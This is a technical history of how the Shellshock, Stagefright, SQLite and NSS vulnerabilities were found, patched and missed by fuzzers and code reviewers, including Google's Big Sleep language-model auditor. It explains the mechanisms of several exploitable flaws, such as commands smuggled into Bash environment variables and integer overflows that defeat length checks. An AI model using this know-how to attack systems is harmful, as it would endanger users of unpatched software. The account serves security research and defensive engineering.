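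Each new copy of Bash searched its variables for values that started with `() {`. According to *Shellshock timeline* (Chazelas, 2014), the code then just replaced the equals sign between the name and the value with a space and interpreted the result. This text looked exactly like a function definition in a script, so Bash could use its ordinary parser, the part of the program that works out which commands a text contains. But Bash also runs any commands that follow a function definition in a script, so any text after the function's closing brace ran as soon as Bash started, even if nobody used the function.

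Normal use never triggered this flaw. Bash added nothing after the closing brace when it exported a function, so no legitimate variable contained trailing commands (Bachmeyer, 2025, *How to do secure coding and create secure software*).

The flaw was dangerous because environment variables can contain text from strangers. Under CGI, an old standard for running programs in response to web requests, the server copies parts of each request, including cookies and the name of the visitor's browser, into environment variables. An attacker could send a short function definition and a command in place of the browser's name. If the server then started Bash for any reason, Bash ran the command. *Bash gets shellshocked* (Edge, 2014) lists other routes, through mail servers, restricted remote logins and the scripts that set up a computer's network connection. Debian and Ubuntu were less exposed because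 they use a smaller shell for most scripts. *Shellshock* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that attackers soon used the flaw to build a network of hijacked machines, which attacked systems at the US Department of Defense.

### Chazelas's guess and the age of the flaw

In July 2014 Chazelas had reported a flaw in the GNU C library that, combined with some of Bash's design choices, let certain users break into servers that store code. He describes what followed in *how was the shellshock bash vulnerability found* (2014). He was thinking about SSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. It often accepts any environment variable whose name starts with `LC_`, so that people can keep their language settings. He vaguely remembered that Bash exported functions through environment variables, and wondered how it read them back in. He told Wheeler in *Stéphane Chazelas* (2014) that he thought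 Bash might well do so in "the very simplest way", which would be a big security hole.

His first test showed that he had misremembered the format. The second showed that Bash ran a command hidden in a variable's name. The third showed that Bash also ran a command placed in the value, which was much worse because attackers can often choose a variable's value but rarely its name.

Chazelas suspected the original Shellshock flaw from his knowledge of how such features tend to be built and confirmed it with three short experiments, rather than through code review in the usual sense.

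Brian Fox, then Bash's lead developer, added the feature that contained the flaw on 5 August 1989 and released it in version 1.03 on 1 September. The flaw was 25 years and seven weeks old when it became public. Fox had explained the mechanism in a public post a week after the release, but Bash's manual said only that Bash could export functions, not how. Early reports, including Edge's, dated the flaw to about 1992, and Chazelas at first thought that the feature had arrived in a later version. He corrected this on 4 October 2014, after Eric Kobrin of the internet company Akamai had found an old change log and a discussion from the time.

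Fox later told *Wired*, in an interview that Wheeler quotes, that so many years without such a bug was "a pretty impressive ratio of usage to bugs found". But ordinary use could not reveal this bug, and hardly anyone was searching. Zalewski (2014), in *Healing the bash fork*, thinks someone with a background in Unix security could have spotted the danger just by reading a book on Bash that mentioned function exports. But such people had no reason to think Bash read arbitrary environment variables, so "nobody did" study or test that code. The 25 years are therefore very little evidence of how well reviewers would have done if they had looked.

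### The patches of September 2014

Chazelas reported the flaw on 12 September to Chet Ramey, Bash's maintainer, and to the security teams of several Linux distributions. Ramey wrote a patch within five and a half hours, but it was easy to bypass. The group kept the flaw secret for twelve days while it worked on a better patch. Chazelas's *Shellshock timeline* mentions a debate during this time about whether to harden Bash more broadly, so some of them may have seen the weakness of a narrow fix. The fix they published on 24 September was still narrow. It made Bash stop at the end of a function definition, but Bash still sent every variable that began with `() {` to its parser.

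Florian Weimer, of the Linux company Red Hat, announced the flaw publicly and within three hours wrote that he was worried, because a bug anywhere in the parser could now let an attacker into the machine. Seven hours after the announcement, Tavis Ormandy, the Google researcher whose earlier work had inspired AFL, posted an input that got past the patch. It contained a malformed definition that the parser did not finish processing. The parser carried the remainder over into the command Bash was supposed to run next, took the first word of that command for a file name, and created an empty file. Attackers could use this only in some setups. The US National Vulnerability Database gave the second flaw the maximum score of 10, but Zalewski considered it much less dangerous than the original.

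Two more parser errors followed almost immediately. Weimer and Todd Sabin independently found that a definition with more than ten redirections, which are instructions that change where input comes from or where output goes, overflowed a fixed-size array. Weimer also found that the parser miscounted by one when a definition contained loops nested deeply enough. Neither error seemed very useful to an attacker.

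On 26 September Ramey released a patch for Ormandy's flaw. Wheeler complained the same day that this was a game of "whack-a-mole", because the parser "was never designed to be security-relevant" and was bound to contain many more errors.

### Zalewski's AFL run

Meanwhile, Zalewski had begun fuzzing the parser with AFL. His seed was a single valid function definition, 28 characters long, that contained a second function and an instruction to create an empty file. A small wrapper put each test case into an environment variable and started Bash with nothing else to run.

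AFL had no information about shell syntax, but it derived around 1,000 distinct test cases from this seed. It kept the opening `() {` intact, since Bash ignored any variable without it. For the first few hours it hit only the flaws that Ormandy and Sabin had already reported. Then it found a new crash, now listed as CVE-2014-6277, and a few hours later it found the input for CVE-2014-6278.

Zalewski (2014), in *the other bash RCEs (CVE-2014-6277 and CVE-2014-6278)*, says the run took "a couple of hours on a single core". That seems a little short for that sequence, but the run took little computing by any standard. He adds that AFL found three of the four flaws already reported, but does not say which one it missed. The four must include Chazelas's original, because only three others were public.

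CVE-2014-6277 was a memory error. A script can give a command its input as lines of text followed by an end marker, and Bash's parser keeps the address of that marker in a small record. For certain malformed function definitions, the parser never filled in the address, and later copied text from wherever the leftover bytes in memory pointed. Zalewski showed that an attacker could choose those bytes. He filled part of the definition with the letter A, and Bash crashed trying to read from an address made up of A's. Running commands this way would still have taken some ingenuity. Bash has compile-time options that make the attack harder by overwriting new memory with a fixed value, but many Linux distributions had left at least one of them off.

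CVE-2014-6278 was simpler and more serious. When a redirection contained one command nested inside another, Bash could stop parsing partway without resetting the parser's state, then run whatever text came next. An attacker only had to put a command there, much as with the original flaw. Zalewski's example worked on Bash 4.2 and 4.3 but not on much older versions. He suspected that a change a few years earlier had introduced the error, so it may have been much newer than the flaw Chazelas found.

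Both flaws could be exploited on machines that had the official patches of 24 and 26 September. By then people had discussed the parser privately for twelve days and searched it publicly for several days, so lack of interest can't explain why these errors were still unknown. Skilled people had found three errors in that time, and AFL then found two more, both more dangerous than the first three.

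Nobody had fully audited Bash when the fuzzer found these flaws. By Wheeler's count, it contains about 100,000 lines of C, too many for anyone to audit in a few days. The topics that Chazelas lists from the private discussion are the patch, ways of attacking it and plans for disclosure, not a systematic reading of the parser. It is also unclear whether Ormandy, Sabin and Weimer found their errors by reading code or by trying inputs. The episode is good evidence that a hurried search by experts can leave serious flaws that a fuzzer finds with few resources. It is weaker evidence about what a full audit would miss.

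Zalewski's fuzzing with AFL also built on what earlier researchers had found. Chazelas had shown that untrusted text could reach Bash's parser, and without that knowledge Zalewski would have had little reason to put test cases into an environment variable.

### Whether a fuzzer would have found the original flaw

Shellshock made Bash run a command and then carry on normally. In October 2014 Bustamante López (2014), in *Testing for Shellshock ... combinatorics and latest(Shellshock) Bash Vulnerability*, asked how a test program could recognise a flaw that caused no crash and that people had missed for more than 20 years. He had considered fuzzing Bash but dropped the idea mainly for this reason. Ramey (2014), in the same discussion, agreed because most generated inputs aren't valid commands, so Bash's error messages are usually correct and somebody has to pick out the few wrong ones. He still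 thought AFL had proved useful, since it had found bugs "that had been in bash for years and never reported".

*Bash bug* (2014), by TrustInSoft, a company that sells tools for proving programs correct, explains why Heartbleed was easier to recognise than Shellshock. Heartbleed read past the end of a buffer, which is always an error. Bash is meant to run commands, so a tool would need a detailed specification of which commands Bash should run, and when, to recognise Shellshock as a flaw.

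For this feature, however, a short specification would have been enough. If Bash starts with a function in a variable and no other work to do, it should store the function and exit without creating files or starting other programs. Zalewski describes similar signs of failure, namely that Bash creates a file, starts another program, or crashes. His seed suited this test because it contained an instruction to create a file. If a mutation moved that instruction outside the function's braces, an unpatched Bash would run it and create a new file. AFL does not report new files, so the tester has to watch for them.

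CVE-2014-6278 is the best evidence that fuzzing can find a flaw like the original Shellshock bug. It also let attackers run commands without a crash, and AFL led Zalewski to it within hours. A fuzzer with the same seed and checks would very probably have found the original flaw, though one that only looked for crashes would probably have missed it.

The seed also mattered because, starting from ordinary text, AFL would first have had to produce the four characters `() {`, which is hard if the program checks all four at once. To include those characters in the seed, a tester had to already know about the obscure feature that others had overlooked.

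Fuzzers have since gained better checks of this kind. Google's *Fuzzing beyond memory corruption* (2022) describes SystemSan, which detects attempts to run arbitrary commands. OSS-Fuzz used it to find a flaw in TinyGLTF, a library for loading 3D models, that let a model file run commands on the user's computer. Such a flaw is easier to detect there than in Bash, because a model loader should never run commands from a file.

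In that discussion, Chazelas (2014) also gave a case that such checks do not settle. When Bash does arithmetic with a variable, it can run a command contained in the variable's text. A script that does arithmetic on text from an untrusted source therefore has a problem much like Shellshock. He argued that a fuzzer can't be set to look for this until somebody has identified it as a problem. Ramey replied that the behaviour was documented and intended.

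### Weimer's fix

Weimer posted a different kind of patch on 25 September, building on suggestions by Zalewski and the developer Eric Blake. With his patch, Bash treats a variable as a function only if its name starts with `BASH_FUNC_` and ends with `()`. Ramey released the official version two days later, which uses `%%` instead of `()`.

The patch works because attackers usually control a variable's contents but not its name. A web server stores a visitor's cookie in a variable called `HTTP_COOKIE`, whatever the cookie contains. Bash no longer passes that text to the parser, so the text can't trigger any errors that remain there. An attacker who could also choose any name could already take over the machine in other ways, such as by changing `PATH` so that the system ran the wrong programs.

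The patches for individual flaws kept Bash safe only if its parser handled every hostile input correctly. Weimer's patch worked as long as attackers could not choose a certain kind of environment variable name. He posted it before AFL found either of the new flaws, and machines that had it were safe from both.

The parser remained faulty for a while. On 1 October, with the new naming rule in place, Boeck could still trigger both of the flaws AFL had found by using the special names or typing the commands himself. Kobrin (2014), in *More parser odities*, showed the same day that a strange function name could make Bash define the wrong function. Solar Designer (2014), in a reply to Kobrin, said that these were no longer security problems, and that even the patch for the original flaw had become unimportant. He regretted that the individual parser errors had CVE numbers but the exposure of the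 parser did not, since he thought the exposure was the one thing that needed fixing.

Chazelas thought more fuzzing of the parser would now be a waste. Ramey wanted it anyway because he cared about ordinary crashes. By 5 October he had released patches for all the reported errors.

Weimer kept function exports because people used them, especially in test software. NetBSD and FreeBSD, two Unix-like systems, switched off automatic imports by default, so users have to ask for them. Wheeler would prefer both protections, since Weimer's works only if no program lets an attacker choose one of the special names.

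Neither protection helps a machine that never received the update. On 2 October 2025, eleven years after Ramey released the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2014-6278 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have used, according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026).

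## Stagefright and the mix of fuzzing and code reading

Stagefright is the library that Android uses to play and examine audio and video files. In July 2015 Joshua Drake, a researcher at the mobile security company Zimperium, announced flaws in it that could let an attacker take over a phone by sending it a message. He found about half of them with AFL and the others by reading the code around crashes that a simpler fuzzer had caused. Engineers at Intel had already discovered three of those others with their own fuzzer, but Google's attempt to fix them had failed.

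### Files from strangers

A phone reads a video's metadata, such as its length, title and picture size, whenever it shows a thumbnail or adds the file to the photo gallery. Be'er points out in *Metaphor* that a phone therefore only has to parse a malicious file to be attacked, even if its owner never plays it. According to *Stagefright*, Drake's slides for his 2015 talk at the Black Hat security conference, just opening the messaging app or rotating the screen could run the vulnerable code.

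Drake counted at least 11 ways for a stranger's file to reach the library, including web pages, downloads, email, Bluetooth and memory cards. He considered MMS, the system for sending pictures and video by text message, the most frightening. An attacker needed only a phone number to send a video, and Google's Hangouts and Messenger apps processed it while preparing the notification, before the phone's owner knew that a message had arrived.

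Stagefright ran inside a background process called mediaserver, which did most of Android's media work. On all 51 devices Drake surveyed, mediaserver could use the camera, record sound, connect to the Internet and configure Bluetooth. On 27 of them it also belonged to the powerful "system" group. Android restarted the process whenever it crashed, so an attacker whose first attempt failed could keep trying.

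Google made Stagefright an option in Android 2.2, in 2010, and the default from 2.3. Avraham, Drake and Bassen (2015), in *Experts Found a Unicorn in the Heart of Android*, wrote that every version from 2.2 on was vulnerable, or 95 percent of Android devices, an estimated 950 million. All of these devices had the flawed code, but some were harder to attack than others. Drake demonstrated an attack on Android 4.0, but rated later versions exploitable only "in theory" because they place code and data at less predictable addresses. Mark Brand, of Google's Project Zero security research team, soon built an attack that worked on a Nexus 5 phone with Android 5.

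### Drake's two rounds

Drake chose Stagefright partly because users had publicly complained about mediaserver crashes and partly because others had already published work on fuzzing it. He concentrated on MPEG-4, the format of `.mp4` files, which had the most code. An MPEG-4 file is a series of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type and some data, and chunks can contain other chunks. A single function in Stagefright handled between 80 and 140 chunk types, depending on the Android version.

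For the first round, Drake wrote a basic fuzzer with no coverage guidance and ran it on real Android devices for about a week. He started from the smallest video he could get, a 25 KB file named `meow.3gp`, rather than a carefully built set of seeds. The fuzzer caused about 6,200 crashes, which he traced to about 20 distinct bugs. None was very interesting to an attacker.

He read the code while the fuzzer ran, and whenever it found a crash, he read the surrounding lines. He found about five memory corruptions near the crashes, which became CVE-2015-1538 and CVE-2015-1539. In Isosceles' *The Legacy of Stagefright* (2023), Ben Hawkes, a former member of Project Zero, describes this work as a line-by-line audit of areas that the crashes had shown to be fragile.

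Someone reading the code can learn from an uninteresting crash in a way that a fuzzer can't. A programmer who forgot to check one length may have forgotten to check the next, and a reader who has seen the first omission knows what to look for. It is hard to say how much the crashes helped Drake, because he was reading the same code anyway and might have found the flaws without them.

In the second round he used AFL. He wrote a fuzz target for Stagefright and moved the work from phones to powerful computers, where he ran it for about three weeks at roughly 3,200 tests a second. If that rate held throughout, AFL ran nearly six billion tests. The work used over six months of processor time. He ran AFL with and without AddressSanitizer, and for part of the time gave it a dictionary, a list of strings that it can insert whole. A dictionary helps with four-letter chunk types, which AFL would otherwise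 be unlikely to produce. He fixed bugs as they appeared and occasionally restarted the fuzzer.

AFL found five more critical flaws and many less serious crashes. By the end, in Drake's words, "the code fuzzed clean".

Nine of the ten critical flaws on Drake's list were integer overflows, including subtractions that wrapped around below zero. The tenth was a buffer over-read. Drake sent Google his first patches in early April and was fixing bugs as he went, so AFL probably had little chance to find the flaws he had already found by reading. The even split between the rounds therefore doesn't mean that reading and AFL are equally good at finding such errors.

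### The Intel flaws and the failed fix

Alexandru Blanda and his team at Intel had fuzzed the same library before Drake. *MFFA* (2015) describes their tool, whose scripts sent malformed media files to many Android devices, had Stagefright's command-line program decode them, and recorded the crashes. Another program then sorted the results to find the distinct bugs. Drake writes that the team reported "tons of things", and that Google accepted seven as security issues and fixed three in Android's public code. These three were integer overflows in `SampleTable.cpp`.

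Stagefright reads tables from a video, such as the one that gives the timing of its frames. Each entry in the timing table takes 8 bytes, as two 4-byte numbers. Stagefright read the number of entries from the video, multiplied it by 8, and reserved that much memory. A count of 536,870,913 entries would require 4,294,967,304 bytes, which is more than a 32-bit number can hold. The result wrapped around to 8, so Stagefright reserved only 8 bytes for the whole table.

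Robert Shih, a Google engineer, wrote the fix in July 2014. Shih, in *SampleTable*, added a few lines that calculate the size first, store it in a 64-bit variable, and reject the video if the size is above the 32-bit limit:

`uint64_t allocSize = mTimeToSampleCount * 2 * sizeof(uint32_t);`

This check did not work on a 32-bit phone, even though a 64-bit variable has plenty of room for the true size. In C, the types of the numbers being multiplied determine how the multiplication is done, and the type of the variable that stores the result has no effect. On a 32-bit phone all three numbers have 32 bits, so the program multiplied them in 32 bits, lost the overflow, and only then stored the remaining 8 in the larger variable. Since 8 is below the limit, the video passed. Every other video passed too, because the result of a 32-bit multiplication can never exceed the largest 32-bit number.

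INCIBE's *CVE-2014-7915* (2015), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, links one of the Intel flaws to this fix and lists Android 5.0 as safe. Drake found all three flaws still there in his first round. They are three of the four flaws under CVE-2015-1538, so a fuzzer had found, about a year earlier, more than half of the flaws usually credited to his reading. In these three cases, his reading added the discovery that the fix did not work.

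Drake presented the failed check at Black Hat as "embarrassing, but educational", and quoted another programmer's remark that the error is typical of inexperienced C hackers. His correction, the Android Open Source Project's *Fix several ineffective integer overflow checks*, was also incomplete. It made the compiler treat the last number in the multiplication as 64-bit, but C multiplies from left to right, so two of the three checks still multiplied the number of entries by 2 in 32 bits. A video with a stated count of 2,147,483,649 entries passed the check, because doubling that number gives 4,294,967,298, which wraps round to 2, and 2 times 4 is again 8.

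Jia (2015) finally repaired these two checks in *SampleTable* by widening the first number instead of the last. The table shows the size each version calculates for the two problem values.

| Version of the check | 536,870,913 entries | 2,147,483,649 entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shih, July 2014 | 8 bytes, accepted | 8 bytes, accepted |
| Drake, spring 2015 | 4,294,967,304 bytes, rejected | 8 bytes, accepted |
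| Jia, June 2015 | 4,294,967,304 bytes, rejected | 17,179,869,192 bytes, rejected |

Three programmers who knew which error they were looking for needed three attempts to get one line right. There is no public account of how carefully anyone reviewed the first two attempts. Google handled Drake's patches quickly. He wrote one of them, *Fix integer overflow during MP4 atom processing* (Drake, 2015), late on 8 April, and a Google engineer committed it about 20 hours later. That was good for users, but it left little time to check the arithmetic. A single test video with too many entries would have shown that Shih's check never rejected anything.

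### The patch that several people saw through

One of the five flaws from the AFL round was in the code for subtitles, which arrive in chunks of type `tx3g`. To join each new chunk to the subtitles it had already stored, Stagefright added the two lengths, reserved a buffer of that size and copied the old text into it. If the sum wrapped round, the buffer was too small. Drake wrote a patch on 4 May 2015 that subtracts the new chunk's length from the largest 32-bit number and rejects the file unless the remainder is larger than the length of the stored text (Drake (2015), in *Fix integer overflow when handling MPEG4 tx3g atom*).

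This would be correct if the chunk's length were a 32-bit number, but MPEG-4 also allows 64-bit lengths, and Stagefright stored every chunk length in 64 bits. With a large enough length, the subtraction goes below zero and wraps round to a big number, so the file passes the check. In Brand's test, the phone had stored 24 bytes of subtitles, and the next chunk's length was given as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, the largest 64-bit number. Adding 24 to that wraps round to 23, so the program copied 24 bytes into a 23-byte buffer.

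Brand writes that the check looks sufficient "to a casual glance", but several people looked more closely and found problems. Researchers at the security company Exodus Intelligence noticed severe problems with the patch in late July, before they could test it (iTnews' *Google's broken Stagefright patch leaves Android users at risk*). When Google sent the update to phones in August, Jordan Gruskovnjak of Exodus made a video that crashed an updated Nexus 5. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero had seen the error as well, and Avraham and Drake list the Exodus report as a duplicate of Project Zero's.

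Techaeris' *Latest Android Security Patch Said To Be Flawed Itself* (2015) quotes Exodus's complaint that the patch was four lines long and that Google's engineers had "(presumably) reviewed" it. Google confirmed the new flaw, now CVE-2015-3864, but was still distributing the faulty update on 13 August, as SecurityWeek reported. The working fix followed on 9 September.

The people who caught this error were reading a few lines they knew were important, while the whole industry was watching. Google's engineers had the same lines for almost three months. Reviewers can evidently find this kind of mistake, so the failure to catch it before release probably had more to do with how closely they looked, though nobody has published what that review involved.

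AFL, however, seems to have missed it. Drake wrote the patch while he was still reporting flaws to Google, and he fixed bugs as he fuzzed, so the code that "fuzzed clean" very likely included the faulty check. A file can trigger the error only if one of its tracks has a valid subtitle chunk followed by a second whose ordinary length field is 1, which makes the parser read a 64-bit length instead. AFL may never have produced that combination.

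The error may also have been absent from the program that AFL was testing. If Drake compiled Stagefright for a 64-bit computer, the limit in the check would have been the largest 64-bit number. The check would then have been correct, and fuzzing that build could not have exposed the flaw. The flaw still existed on nearly every phone because mediaserver was a 32-bit process at the time, even on 64-bit phones.

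A second group of Stagefright flaws, known as "Stagefright 2.0", followed soon after the announcement. Google fixed them later in 2015, according to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities. CIO's *Google fixes Android bugs, including lingering Mediaserver flaw* reported that Google had patched more than two dozen mediaserver flaws since August. Avraham and Drake found media flaws in every monthly Android security bulletin up to September 2016, when 11 of the 55 listed flaws affected mediaserver.

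Most of these don't contradict Drake's result, since he had fuzzed only the MPEG-4 code and mediaserver handled many other formats. Some came closer to contradicting it. Google later fixed another integer overflow in `SampleTable.cpp`, the file with the three failed checks (Android Open Source Project's *DO NOT MERGE*). In September 2022, Baker fixed one in the MPEG-4 parser itself and confirmed the fix with an input from a fuzzer (*Fix Unsigned-integer-overflow in MPEG4Extractor*, 2022). The parser had changed a good deal by then, so this flaw may not have existed in 2015. A clean fuzzing run makes more flaws of the same kind less likely, but only in the code and build that the fuzzer tested.

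### How many experts had looked

Stagefright had received very little expert review before 2015. Be'er writes that the library "didn't get much attention" until Drake's announcement. Drake complained of an apparent lack of proactive research on Android security, and told Business Insider that the flaws came from "hastily written code" (*An obscure bug at the heart of Android*). Hawkes, who worked at Google at the time, remembers a small Android security team that worked on malicious apps and lock screen bypasses. He also says that practically nothing on Android was being fuzzed in 2015.

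A few outsiders had looked for bugs before Drake, all by fuzzing. Charlie Miller fuzzed an Android media player in 2008 and crashed mediaserver, but that was before Stagefright replaced the older media engine. Besides Intel's team, a group in Singapore had built a system for fuzzing mobile devices and found several bugs. Drake thought their analysis was weak, and he could not tell whether anyone had fixed the bugs. There is no record of anyone auditing the MPEG-4 code before Drake, who found about five serious flaws in roughly a week of reading it.

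Stagefright is therefore poor evidence that experts overlook flaws in code they have reviewed. It is better evidence that reviewers miss mistakes in small patches. In three cases the patch was wrong, even though at least a few engineers must have read it with the specific flaw in mind.

Google's *Android Security 2015 Year In Review* (2016) reports that the company released patches for 173 Android flaws in 2015, 94 more than in 2014, and that only 15 of them came out before August. Google attributes the increase mainly to its reward programme, which began paying researchers for Android flaws on 16 June. This suggests that many flaws had gone unfound until more people looked for them.

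### Changes to Android after the disclosure

On 5 August 2015, the day of Drake's talk, Google began publishing monthly security updates for Android. Manufacturers had already been receiving patches privately, but there was no regular public schedule. According to Hawkes's summary of a reply from Jeff Vander Stoep, an Android security engineer, the programme was nearly ready and Stagefright brought it forward by a month or two. Zuk Avraham, Zimperium's founder, doubts that manufacturers such as Samsung would have joined without the scandal. Google also stopped Hangouts and Messenger from processing media automatically. As of April 2016, it knew of no successful attack on a real user's phone, although ready-made attack kits already included Stagefright.

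The deeper changes came with Android 7 in 2016. Google's *Hardening the media stack* (2016) describes how engineers compiled the media code with checks for integer overflow, including unsigned overflow, which C permits, and left the checks on in the phones sold to the public. When a calculation overflows, the process now stops before using the result. Google uses Drake's subtitle patch as its example and shows that the new check would have stopped the attack even though the patch was faulty.

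The compiler adds these checks without anyone having to notice which calculations are dangerous. Switching them on still took a lot of human work, because the media code contained many harmless overflows that the checks would have turned into crashes during normal use. The engineers fixed most of these overflows, then reviewed the rest and marked them as safe.

Google also split mediaserver into several processes, each with only the privileges it needs. The code that parses files can no longer reach the camera, the microphone or the Internet, so an attacker who takes control of it needs a second flaw to do much harm. Like Weimer's change to Bash, this protects users from parser errors that nobody has found yet.

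Google now fuzzes essentially all the media formats that Android itself supports, according to Hawkes. He wrote in 2023 that there had been no serious remote attack on the media code since Stagefright. Google had introduced the fuzzing, the overflow checks and the separate processes within a few years of each other, so he could not say how much each had contributed.

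## Better-tested software, and what fuzzing found and missed there

Heartbleed, Shellshock and the Stagefright flaws sat in code that hardly anyone had searched. Researchers also found old or dangerous flaws in programs that had been tested much more thoroughly. The developers of the database engine SQLite test every branch of its core. Mozilla's encryption library NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz, and the video library FFmpeg is a favourite target of fuzzing researchers. Fuzzers had already run on all three for years, so the flaws found in them are also evidence about the limits of fuzzing.

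### SQLite's tests and Zalewski's run

Browsers, phones and many other products use the SQLite library to store data. It has about 155,800 lines of code, and its developers have written far more code to test it. One test suite, TH3, has over a million lines of C and 50,362 test cases, according to SQLite's documentation. The developers run about 248.5 million tests before each release. Another suite runs 7.2 million queries and compares SQLite's answers with those of four other database engines, so nobody has to work out the right answers by hand.

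TH3 tests every branch in SQLite's core in both directions. According to an older copy of SQLite's documentation, the tests also reach 100 percent modified condition/decision coverage, a stricter standard used for aircraft software. If a decision depends on several conditions, the tests must show that each can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "continue if A and B are true", this takes three tests: one with both true, one with only A true and one with only B true.

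Even this standard leaves most of a program's possible behaviour untested. If a function has 20 independent branches in a row, two tests can cover them all, one taking every branch one way and the other taking the opposite way each time. But there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, routes through the function. Coverage tools also can't measure a check that the developers forgot to write, as Wheeler pointed out.

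In April 2015 Zalewski reported AFL's results on SQLite in *Finding bugs in SQLite, the easy way*. Database query languages like SQL are difficult for a fuzzer because random changes to a valid command nearly always produce nonsense. The post explains that AFL can usually work out the grammar from its coverage measurements. Zalewski helped it with a dictionary of SQLite's reserved words and some seeds. The run produced 22 test cases that crashed SQLite, according to *Hacker News 4月14日热帖*, a Chinese summary of the post. The causes included null pointers, pointers the program had never set, and faulty checks on memory bounds.

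These flaws mattered only where an attacker could send their own SQLite commands, which most programs don't allow. Some browsers did, through a feature called WebSQL that let web pages use a database. Zalewski (2015), in *several issues in SQLite (+ catching up on several other bugs)*, still described SQLite as "very well-tested and robust".

Walton (2015), in a reply on the same mailing list, quotes Zalewski as saying that he also sent SQLite's developers some 50 to 60 failed assertions at their request. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition that should always hold. A debug build, the version developers use for testing, stops if the condition is false, while the version for users normally leaves the check out. Zalewski thought most of these failures had nothing to do with security, but he found the team "extremely responsive", even at weekends. Loden (2015) pointed to a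 change the developers had made to SQLite itself so that AFL could test it better.

Most of the flaws Zalewski found were gone by version 3.8.9. In May, The Fuzzing Project's *Two invalid read errors / heap overflows in SQLite (TFPA 006/2015)* (2015) reported two more memory errors in that version. A two-character command triggered one of them.

Miller's fuzzer had crashed many UNIX utilities before AFL arrived in 2014, so SQLite's documentation can't be right in general that fuzzing "was not an effective way to find bugs until 2014". The claim is more plausible for SQL. SQLite's developers had generated random SQL before AFL, but it usually produced an error such as "no such table" before the deeper code could run. They later built their own fuzzer, dbsqlfuzz, which tries about 500 million mutations a day.

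Other people's fuzzers still found flaws in SQLite. *Exploring and Exploiting the SQLite* is a conference talk by researchers who discovered five vulnerabilities in November 2018 and used them to attack Chrome and the Google Home speaker. The talk's abstract reports seven more, found by fuzzing particular parts of SQLite, although Google was already running fuzzers designed around the structure of SQL. Fuzzing with one method of generating inputs can evidently miss flaws that another method exposes.

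### Big Sleep and a column numbered minus one

Google Project Zero (2024) tried a different method on SQLite, language-model auditing, in which an AI model reads code, guesses at flaws and runs the program to test its guesses. Google's system, Big Sleep, used the Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The team picked SQLite because another AI system had just found a less serious bug there during a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* describes that system, which also wrote a patch for the bug and won its makers 2 million dollars.

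Google's researchers had the model start from recent changes to SQLite's code rather than search all of it. They removed the trivial changes by hand and asked the model to look for related problems that each remaining change might have left unfixed. Human researchers often work this way.

In the successful run, the model first flagged two query-planning functions as suspect. Its first test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked an extension the test needed. The model searched the code for a substitute and chose `generate_series`, which produces a table of numbers. It then wrote a query that crashed the program, though the cause differed slightly from the one it had been looking for. Its descriptions of the problem had been vague until then, but after the crash it explained the cause exactly.

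SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0 and uses −1 for the row's built-in identifier. The code for `generate_series` took a column number from the query, subtracted 1, and used the result as a position in an array. The code was written for positions 0 to 2. For the row identifier, the result was −2, so SQLite wrote to memory before the start of the array.

The programmer had stated the correct condition on the next line, in an assertion that the position must lie between 0 and 2. The version for users does not run assertions, so nothing in it would have stopped the faulty write. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before any official release contained it. Because the flaw was new, the case provides little evidence of how long flaws survive.

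The SQLite flaw helps explain why fuzzers miss things. OSS-Fuzz tested SQLite without `generate_series`, and a second fuzz target contained an older version of the function that did not have the flaw. After the discovery, Google's team ran AFL on the same program that the model had used. The seeds included both of the necessary keywords, but AFL failed to find the flaw in 150 hours of processor time. Adding the keywords to its dictionary did not help much either. A query about an ordinary column follows the same branches as a query about the row identifier, so AFL cannot detect that it is getting closer.

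The shortest query that triggers the flaw is one line long. Google's team concluded that AFL had reached "a natural saturation point" on SQLite, but conceded that AFL is poorly suited to SQL and that a fuzzer written for this target would probably have done at least as well as the 2024 model. In July 2025 they announced a more serious result, a memory flaw that, unlike the first, had reached users. It affected every version of SQLite before 3.50.2, according to The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025).

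### NSS and the signature that did not fit

NSS checks digital signatures, which are long numbers that prove who issued a document or a website's certificate. In 2021 Ormandy found that NSS copied a signature into a 2,048-byte memory buffer without checking that it fitted. The buffer was big enough for keys of 16,384 bits, far longer than anyone uses, but a signature could be bigger.

Ormandy (2021) prints the code for RSA-PSS, one of the affected signature types. That code does contain a length check, which rejected any signature whose length differed from what the key called for. But the key came from the same untrusted source as the signature, so a signature that was too long passed if the key was equally long. A reader in a hurry could easily have mistaken this check for the missing one.

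The original code dates from 17 October 2003, and a reorganisation in June 2012 made the mistake exploitable. The developers repeated the mistake in 2017 when they added RSA-PSS.

Ormandy writes that "the vendor did everything right". Mozilla paid outsiders for reporting flaws, fuzzed NSS with its own tools as well as through OSS-Fuzz, kept a large test suite, and built a version with AddressSanitizer every night. Coverity's static analyser had scanned the code since 2008. Google also tested NSS separately until 2015, while Chrome still used it. The flaw was not behind a checksum or in rarely used code, and AddressSanitizer could easily detect it. Nearly all of these precautions are automated, however, so NSS is stronger evidence about testing than about people reading code.

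Ormandy gives three reasons why the fuzzers missed it. First, Mozilla fuzzed the parts of NSS separately. One fuzz target decoded random data into keys and other objects, then discarded them. It might well have produced an oversized key, but it never used a key to check a signature.

Mozilla also limited the fuzzers' inputs to 10,000 bytes, although NSS accepts much larger ones. Ormandy recommends raising the limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a TLS server can present. The limit was probably the least important of the three reasons, since a key and a signature of just over 2,048 bytes each would take up less than half of it.

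The last reason was that OSS-Fuzz's coverage report was misleading. It combined the coverage of all of NSS's fuzz targets and showed that fuzzers were running the signature code extensively. But the targets that ran this code used fixed certificates, and the fuzzer only changed the messages around them, so the faulty copy could run any number of times without receiving a signature that was too long. Ormandy suggests publishing the coverage of each fuzz target separately, which would at least show whether the one that varies certificates reaches the code that uses them.

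He found the flaw while trying out two new ideas. His fuzzer recorded the chain of function calls that led to each piece of code, and it could insert objects from one certificate into another. He wished the discovery had confirmed the ideas' value, but saw "no reason this bug couldn't have been found earlier" with much simpler fuzzing.

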